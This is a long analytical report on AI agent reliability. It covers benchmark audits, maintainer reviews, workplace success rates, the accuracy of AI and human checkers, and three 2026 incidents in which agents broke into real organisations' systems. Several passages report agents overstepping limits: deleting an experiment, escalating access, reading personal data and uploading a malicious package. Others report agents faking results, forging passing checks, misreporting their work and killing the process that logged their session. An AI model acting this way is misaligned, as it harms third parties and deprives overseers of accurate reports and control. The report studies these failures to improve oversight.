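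The remedy depends on the cause. An agent that has lost track of its work needs better information. For example, the scaffold could use the log to list the files the agent opened and give it that list before it writes its report. Punishing mistakes won't help if the agent can't detect them. If training is the problem, developers need to grade reports against the trajectory and reward accurate admissions of failure. They also need to penalise omissions as well as false statements, or an agent that claims too much could learn to leave out what it failed to do. Users can't retrain a model, but they can tell it that an incomplete result is acceptable. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested didn't have that option, because the task required a paper. Pan and colleagues argue that stopping or asking for human review should count as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its reasoning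 is incomplete or unsupported.

If an agent knowingly misreports its work, giving it better information or permission to fail isn't enough. Asking it for more detail may only produce a more convincing account, so its report has to be checked against evidence it doesn't control, such as a log of its actions. This comparison would expose a false claim whatever the cause. In Epoch's test, it would have revealed the undisclosed reruns, but not whether a few failed experiments justified a paper's conclusion, which took an expert in the subject to judge.

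## Runs that pass the check but leave damage or unusable work

An automatic test usually checks only the result that the task asked for. An agent that overwrote the original files while writing the file-conversion script could still pass, because the test does not check those files. A script that no one else can understand or maintain could also pass. The benchmark counts a run as a success if it meets the test's conditions, which rarely cover everything the user cares about.

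### An audit of unsafe actions

Rahman and colleagues looked for hidden harm in all the runs they studied, including those that solved the task. A keyword scan picked out actions that might be unsafe. An AI judge then assessed each one against the full trajectory and recorded whether the task needed the action, whether its effects were reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 65 unsafe actions, most commonly overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Of the 65, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. The task needed none of these actions, but that may partly reflect what counts as unsafe, since a judge is unlikely to object to a deletion the task required. The lack of acknowledgement matters more for oversight, because a monitor that searched the agents' reasoning for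 signs of concern would have found almost none.

In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues describe weeks of computation as lost, though the agent was working in a sandboxed terminal, so this was presumably test material rather than anyone's research. Freeing space was reasonable, but the agent needed to know whether another copy existed before deleting this one. Many of the unsafe actions happened like this, late in a long run, when the agent was trying to free resources and keep going.

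More than half of the unsafe actions (54%) were in steps that the human annotators had labelled correct. A step counts as a mistake only if it derails the task, so deleting someone's experiment could be labelled correct if the agent could still build the project.

According to the paper, a search for fixed text patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the keyword scan that proposed the candidates. The scan may have used a broad list of words, and the comparison a narrower set of patterns. If the scan was the only source of candidates, the judge never assessed harmful actions that contained none of the keywords, and the true number is higher than 65.

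The two AI judges disagreed more about safety than about anything else they assessed. Of about 1,150 solved runs, one judge found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 (0.3%) and the other in 14 (1.2%). The audit is good evidence that a solved run can conceal serious damage, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often this happens. Even at the lower rate, a company that accepted 10,000 solved runs would accept about 25 with such damage.

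Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked their results. Some wrote placeholder solutions, some simulated a finished run and some forged a passing check. In one run scored as solved, the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Faking results goes further than a false completion because the agent falsifies the evidence as well as the report. It happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to expose it.

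The researchers found the fakes among 48 mistakes that fitted none of their categories, but they don't report how many of the 48 were fakes. Their category for fixes that satisfy a test only superficially may include similar behaviour, so the total could be higher than 48.

### Code that passes the tests but needs more work

In these data, destructive actions are rare, but work that passes its tests and still isn't usable is common. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent could not see the developers' tests, and it passed them in 38% of runs.

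METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, four of which had passed the tests. All 15 needed more work before the project could accept them.

| Problem found in review | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
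| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests mostly separated working code from broken code, but they were a poor guide to anything else. METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. This is a rough estimate based on only four submissions, made by people who hadn't written the original code. Both projects also have strict standards, so an employer with looser ones might have accepted some of this work.

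In several other runs, the agent found the developers' own solution online. METR excluded these runs after checking how the agent reached its answer, which a test of the finished code would not reveal.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) put the same question to project maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

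The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their verdicts are noisy too. METR's published figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 68% to allow for the noise raises this to about 55%. If a project merged every AI patch that passed, about 63% of the merged patches would be unacceptable by the maintainers' actual verdicts, or about 45% after the adjustment. If the adjusted figure held more widely, an agent that passes the tests on half of its tasks would produce acceptable work on a little over a quarter of them.

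The tests rarely rejected good work. Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found good work among them for only one issue.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions, which a user might tolerate. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. The mix of these faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

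METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been a problem in all four passing submissions in the earlier study.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and the data are weak evidence about its successors. Across all five models, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments widened by about 10 percentage points a year. Among models that were the best available at their release, it widened by only 4 points a year, and the margin of error is wide enough that the gap may have been shrinking.

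### Three incidents on real systems

Damage inside a sandbox stays there, but in three incidents in 2026, agents entered real systems belonging to other organisations. The models were all running without some of the safeguards that developers add to public releases.

Two of the incidents occurred in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which ask a model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic describes both cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

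In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a route to the internet and entered a machine belonging to an outside organisation. Using a password from a file on that machine, it gained administrator access, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance, and Anthropic does not mention the model restoring the settings. Anthropic discovered the incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate. Its first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained this run.

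In another test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, the model found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the test.

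Anthropic found these runs in July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it had reached by then had detected nothing.

Anthropic later replayed parts of the run to see what might have stopped the model. In the unmodified replays, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time. Adding more evidence that the company was real barely changed this (67%). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model had assumed it had permission and never checked, much like the agent that deleted the experiment without establishing whether that was safe.

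In the third incident, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, a task that did not call for an attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved public and non-public data.

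The agent also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or deleted data. A checker that read only the agent's findings on medical spending would have had little chance of detecting the break-in.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it the following afternoon.

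### What incident reports can and cannot show

An incident report can prove that a kind of failure happens, and a detailed one can show how it happens, but neither can show how often. Anthropic initially found that six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, had broken into real systems. The model had instructions to attack something in these tests, so this rate is not the chance that an agent will do harm in ordinary work.

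The count also depends on how well the developer searches. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other case as serious. But dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the search deliberately included many kinds of records, some from work unrelated to cybersecurity.

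Disclosed incidents are not a random sample. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it prioritises its reviews by the type and severity of the effect on third parties. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but break-ins at outside organisations therefore come to light before cases in which an agent ruins its own user's files. A developer may also disclose more incidents because it searched more thoroughly, so comparing developers by the number they disclose could penalise the most thorough.

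Reports are usually more reliable about what happened than about why. For example, in July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

The July report also noted that the newest of the three models it covered had stopped attacking once it recognised a real company. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from isolated cases. When it later replayed that model from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. A single run, good or bad, is therefore poor evidence of how a model usually behaves.

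### Interrupted runs and rollback

Many tasks leave a system in a worse state halfway through than at either end. Suppose an agent has to rename a field that appears in 40 files of a program. The program works before the agent changes the first file and after it changes the last, but not in between. If the run stops after 20 files, the user is worse off than with no run at all, because the program is broken and someone must work out how far the agent got.

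The chance that a run that stops early leaves the system broken depends on how much of the task the system spends in a broken state. If step 3 of a ten-step task breaks the system and step 8 repairs it, a run that stops after a random one of the first nine steps has a five in nine chance of leaving it broken. An agent that works on a separate copy, and replaces the original only when the copy is ready, can limit that risk to the replacement step.

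A retry can add to the damage. If an agent has paid 30 of 50 invoices when it stops, a second run that starts from the top will pay those 30 twice. Before retrying, the agent needs to find out what the earlier run completed, which is difficult if that run left no reliable record.

Runs can stop partway because they reach a spending limit, crash, give up or are stopped by a monitor. Guidance published in July by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommends mechanisms to halt agents where necessary (ASD (2026)). A halt prevents further harm when an agent is deleting the wrong files, but it can cause harm if it interrupts a sound change. Whoever designs the monitor therefore also has to decide where a run can safely stop and how to restore the system if it stops elsewhere.

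It is hard to say how often interrupted runs leave damage. Rahman and colleagues have a category for partial edits that leave code or data broken, but much of their data excludes runs that timed out, where such damage seems especially likely.

The usual remedy is rollback, which returns a system to a state saved before the run. It works well for files, databases and settings if the saved copy is complete and the agent cannot alter it. Of the 65 unsafe actions in the audit, 49 overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. A backup would probably have made most of these recoverable, so whether an action is irreversible often depends on whether the operator made one beforehand.

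Rollback can't reverse effects outside the saved system, such as a mistaken email that someone has already read. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. Removing the package prevented further installations, and the company could replace its credentials, but neither step could undo the exposure of the data the model had already read.

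Rollback also becomes less useful the longer a problem goes unnoticed. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 54 days after it happened. An organisation that took 54 days to discover damage, but kept backups for only 30, would have no clean copy left. Even if an older copy exists, restoring it erases everything people have done since. Reversing only the agent's changes avoids that loss, but requires a complete log that the agent can't interfere with. In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues audited, the agent killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

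## What records from real use show

Company logs of agents' everyday work include the uneventful runs that incident reports leave out. In 2026 OpenAI published two analyses of how its own researchers use agents, and Google has begun to release similar figures. Agents seem to fail far more often in everyday work than on benchmark tasks of the same length, although part of the difference comes from how the companies measure length and success.

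### What OpenAI counted as success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks from January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Success rates generally rose over the period. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

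In November OpenAI published a second study with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October include tasks that the agent completed after a researcher corrected it, as well as failures. News coverage sometimes missed this. A TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but the underlying estimate is that they complete 25% of them unaided.

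Agents may have completed many more tasks with help. If helped successes outnumbered unaided ones among four-to-eight-hour tasks in March, as they did over the months in the September study, the 13% unaided rate would mean that agents completed more than 26% of these tasks in total. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different methods. The unaided rate matters to someone who wants to leave an agent alone, while the total is a better guide to whether the agent is worth using.

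In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests that an agent can fail often and still be very useful to people who can correct it.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the announcement is about supervised work, not about what agents can do reliably on their own.

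### Differences between kinds of task

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Task length may explain some of this difference, since the two types of work may not take people equally long.

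The 79% overall success rate is also hard to interpret. If most training runs go well, an agent that always reports no problems will usually be right. A researcher who relies on the agent needs to know how many of the real problems it caught, which the overall rate doesn't show.

The spread also makes the improvement since March harder to interpret. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and doesn't improve at either. If monitoring grows from a quarter of its work to half, its average success rate rises from about 39% to 52%. OpenAI saw a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help between January and August, so this shift could explain some of the improvement.

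Changes in delegation can also make success rates understate improvement. As agents get better, researchers may give them harder or vaguer work that would take a person just as long. Sorting tasks by human time doesn't correct for changes in either direction. OpenAI could separate model improvement from changes in delegation by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

### How often people step in

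An intervention rate can't be read as an error rate, because a researcher may step in to correct a mistake, supply a missing detail, or act on a change of mind, and OpenAI does not separate these reasons. Some interventions also fix errors that the agent would have fixed itself, since agents later repaired most of the small errors that Qi and colleagues found in failed runs.

A run may go without intervention because nobody was watching it closely. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's October data, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. At that average, a researcher who spent eight hours only watching agents could give each hour of agent activity about ten minutes of attention. If people watch less closely as they run more agents, interventions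 will become rarer even if the agents make as many mistakes as before.

It is easy to mistake how long agents run for how much they produce. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, including time spent on work that failed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each day OpenAI's researchers work. The article also said the four-to-eight-hour tasks took the agents that long, but those hours are an estimate of how long the tasks would take a person.

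Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generates. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the tasks that people chose to delegate.

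In Anthropic's example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Asking was sensible because deploying a bad fix could have done damage. But if a classifier treated the engineer's answer as an intervention, the run would not count as an unaided success, though it would have if Claude had deployed the fix without asking. A company that set its agents a target for unaided completion could therefore discourage them from asking when they should.

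### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tests agents on tasks it does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and people judge their work by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

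The 65% score is the share of the marking scheme that the work satisfied, not the share of tasks completed. An agent could meet two thirds of the criteria on every task and still never produce work that anyone can use. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met Epoch's employee standard.

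Epoch drew the tasks from its regular work, so they were not limited to jobs that someone already thought an agent could do. But Epoch is one small research organisation, and a standard that every model misses doesn't distinguish near misses from useless work. The models' results should also be judged against how often people would meet the standard, since the maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of the human-written patches.

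### Naam's case against benchmark extrapolations

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the new company figures to attack forecasts that draw on METR's time horizons. He compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters had estimated. Some of those estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters work out how METR's horizons have risen with the index, then use that relationship to convert a newer model's score into a horizon. Naam also attacks *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress.

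| Forecast 80% horizon | Times longer than OpenAI's own | Times longer than Google's own |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated from ECI for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam takes Google's figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. From June to October, Naam finds, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than in the forecasts.

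OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If the tasks in each band cluster around its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the October figures has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. The March figures give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By these estimates, the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

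The 80% figures, however, are sensitive to small changes in the success rates. Moving the two October rates by two percentage points each, in opposite directions, puts the 80% horizon anywhere from 3.5 to 34 minutes. The curve supports the claim that the horizon is well under an hour, but it is too imprecise to measure how fast the horizon is growing.

The ratios above 100 depend on forecasts that were already higher than METR's measurements. The 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, but METR's direct measurements put the *50%* horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. With the usual shapes of the success curve, that implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 8.7 hours, or 22 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's own data therefore support Naam's claim that workplace horizons are tens of times shorter.

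### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections: that ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, and that some workplace tasks are impossible.

The choice of index probably matters little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on ECI overall but 164 on its software-engineering benchmarks. Since METR's tasks are mostly about software, the overall score could overstate Astra's horizon. But two points is half the overall difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and a 33-fold gap is far more than a generation of models would explain.

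If Anthropic's models are well ahead, it is unfair to compare the best model in the world with work done at OpenAI. That could explain why the ratio is about four times higher for the best models (133) than for the matching model (33), but would still leave the ratio of 33 unexplained. Epoch's test also gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic's models escape the problem, since Fable 5.2 missed the employee standard, like the other models tested.

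A more serious objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers try ideas that turn out not to work and ask for things that nobody could do with the available data, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that someone has completed. If a fixed share of tasks at every length is impossible, an agent needs a higher success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. The table shows this effect on a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon.

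| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon. A plausible number of impossible tasks could therefore produce much of Naam's gap, even if the agents were no worse at the rest. It would not explain why OpenAI's 50% horizon, a little over two hours by the rough calculation above, is about one-twelfth of the top of METR's range. The 50% gap is therefore better evidence that something else differs between the benchmark and the workplace.

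The human times may explain that difference. METR's are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own staff on the same repairs. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task it lists at 12 minutes might take a newcomer between one and 3.6 hours. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold, and could account for most or all of the 12-fold gap at 50%. This correction is uncertain because the ratio comes from a small set of repairs to one organisation's software, but it could be larger than any correction on Naam's list.

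Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can take over at work. METR also warns against this, and has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. But the ratio of 33 is weak evidence that agents are 33 times less capable at work than on benchmarks, because the two sides of the comparison may measure length differently and include different shares of impossible tasks. Some of the gap is surely real, since maintainers rejected much of the code that passed its tests and Epoch's staff found the same general shortfall in other kinds of work.

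The cause of the gap may not matter much to a researcher at OpenAI, because an impossible request still uses up a run and the researcher still has to find out that the run failed. It would help to know how often agents recognise an impossible task and say so, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### What the logs leave out

These records cover only work that someone chose to delegate. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well agents would plan research. People also learn which jobs an agent tends to fail at and stop assigning them. A rising success rate may partly reflect users' skill at choosing jobs, and it could fall if a company gave the same agent to people without that experience.

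Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate substantially. Suppose a classifier reviews 100 tasks, labels 32 as successes and 38 as failures, and marks the other 30 as uncertain. The published rate would be 46% (32 of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, even if all 70 definite labels were right. The uncertain tasks are also unlikely to be typical. A program that crashes or a test that passes is easy to classify, while a literature summary or a research plan may have no clear outcome. Excluding such tasks gives the logs some of the benchmarks' bias towards checkable work.

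The classifier can also be wrong about the tasks it does decide. If it relies on the agent's report, it will count false completions as successes. Even if it reads the full trajectory, it will probably miss a silent failure such as the script that drops records with an empty field. If a researcher notices the missing records a month later and fixes the script without returning to the original session, the log will still show a success.

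An error can go unnoticed until after the run that produced it has ended. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematics results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's report on the project's revision history. More fixes followed later that month. A reviewer scoring the runs on the day of release could easily have recorded the three as successes. The errors were found quickly because the results were public and readers were looking for mistakes. Few of the scripts and analyses that agents write inside a company get that scrutiny.

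Success rates also leave out faults that don't make a task fail. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", even as measured success rates doubled. An agent can fulfil the literal request and still leave a colleague with pages of needless code to read.

A company could estimate how many silent failures its logs contain by having people who know the work re-examine a random sample of recorded successes some weeks later. If 20 of 200 were wrong, a published success rate of 46% would fall to about 41%. The sample would have to include runs that nobody had complained about, because that is where the silent failures would be.

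## How well tests, people and AI monitors catch failed runs

Reviewing runs recorded as successes reveals silent failures only if the reviewer can recognise them. A checker's miss rate is the share of failed runs it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags. Automatic code tests raise few false alarms but miss many failures, judging by the maintainers' reviews in METR's study. An AI model that reads the whole trajectory, or a person who examines the result, might catch failures that the tests miss.

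### AI judges of finished runs

Rahman and colleagues gave six AI models the full trajectories of 1,423 runs and asked each model to name the step with the first mistake, or to answer that there was none. Among runs that contained a mistake, the best model named the right step in 26.8% of software-engineering runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% of computer-use runs (GPT-5.5). Accepting any answer within three steps of the right one raised GPT-5.5's software-engineering score from 21.9% to 48.7%. The best score on science runs was 63.2%, but those runs are less than half as long, which leaves fewer steps to choose from.

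The judges did better at telling whether a run had failed, which may be all someone needs to know when deciding whether to use its result. Their best F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of failures caught, were 69.9% for software engineering and 88.2% for computer use. These scores overstate how well the judges did, because failed runs are so common in this benchmark that a judge could score 67.5% and 85.7% by flagging every run. Five of the six judges scored below 67.5% on software engineering.

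The software-engineering set has 306 failed runs and 294 good ones. The published rates imply the following counts for the two judges that differed most:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs caught | 251 (82%) | 97 (32%) |
| Good runs flagged | 161 (55%) | 50 (17%) |
| Runs accepted | 188 | 453 |
| Failures among the accepted runs | 55 (29%) | 209 (46%) |

Without a checker, 51% of accepted runs would be failures. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore lowers that share only a little, while GPT-5.5 lowers it more but rejects over half of the successful runs.

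GPT-5.5's flags would also be less useful for a more reliable agent. If 100 runs in 1,000 failed, GPT-5.5 would catch 82 of them but also flag 493 of the 900 good runs. A reviewer would have to check 575 flagged runs to find those 82 failures, about one in seven, and the other 18 would be among the 425 runs GPT-5.5 accepted.

These rates depend on what counts as a failure. The researchers scored the judges on how well they identified runs that contained a mistake, but agents often recover from mistakes in software engineering. Judging by the researchers' other figures, only about a quarter of the software-engineering runs they analysed failed the task. A judge that sensibly passes a run with a repaired mistake may therefore be scored as missing a failure, which could explain part of Claude Opus 4.6's high miss rate. Newer models may do better than these six.

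AI reviewers do similarly poorly on other kinds of work. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) asked AI code reviewers to find known defects in proposed changes, and the best found about a third. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges had particular trouble noticing what a clinical note left out. It tested five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and more votes per note. Each changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but none made the judges good enough to sort individual notes.

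### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, from an open model with 4 billion parameters. Their annotators had labelled each step right or wrong without explaining why, so the researchers gave the labels to Gemini 3 Flash, asked it to write the reasoning, and kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to reproduce these analyses for about 1,900 runs. They then had Scout write its own analyses and used reinforcement learning to reward those that agreed with the annotators.

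About nine steps in ten are correct, so a judge that approves every step is right most of the time. Its accuracy is 100% on correct steps and 0% on wrong ones, so a reward that averaged the two would still give it 50%. The researchers instead multiplied the two figures, which gives it zero. On failed runs, this product made up 70% of the reward, and the verdict on the whole run determined the other 30%.

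Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models on runs it had not seen, including science runs, a field absent from its training. The researchers also had it choose among several attempts at the same task:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent, one attempt | 81.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
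| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain on terminal tasks is large but amounts to seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench it is six tasks in 500. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which the researchers think explains the difference. A company that uses agents for other kinds of work might therefore need to label its own runs to get a similar benefit.

Choosing among attempts is also easier than deciding whether to accept one. Scout only has to rate a good attempt above a bad one, and if every attempt has failed, it still picks one. These results show that training can improve a judge with few resources, but they don't measure how often a judge misses failures when it has to accept or reject a single run.

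### How many failures a checker must catch

The residual failure rate is the share of failures among the runs a checker has accepted. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability s, and the checker has miss rate m and false alarm rate f. A share 1 − s of all runs fail, and the checker passes m of those, so accepted failures make up (1 − s)m of all runs. Accepted successes make up s(1 − f). The residual failure rate is therefore

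r = (1 − s)m / ((1 − s)m + s(1 − f))

The same relation is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted run is good are

(1 − r)/r = s/(1 − s) · (1 − f)/m

Among the runs a checker passes, the odds of success are the original odds multiplied by (1 − f)/m, where f is the share of successful runs it wrongly flags and m is the share of failed runs it misses. On the software-engineering runs, GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.2. An agent with a 50% success rate has odds of 1 to 1, and 99% reliability means odds of 99 to 1, so reaching 99% by checking alone takes a factor of 99. Even a checker with no false alarms would have to catch about 99% of failures to do this, and one with false alarms would have to catch more.

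| Agent's success rate | Failures to catch for 99% reliability, no false alarms | The same, with GPT-5.5's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 91.3% |

Five judges like GPT-5.5, run in turn, would be enough to reach the factor of 99 if their errors were independent, since 2.5 to the fifth power is about 100. But only about one good run in 53 would pass all five. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, because evidence cited by Pan and colleagues suggests that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. The second judge would then mostly pass the failures that the first one passed.

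The formula assumes that m and f stay the same as the agent improves. For human reviewers in particular, that assumption may be wrong.

### How well people catch errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in another third, and passed them despite a defect in the rest. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks, a miss rate of 61%, even though the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the code is right.

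In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required checks, for instance by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. But they tested a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example might not.

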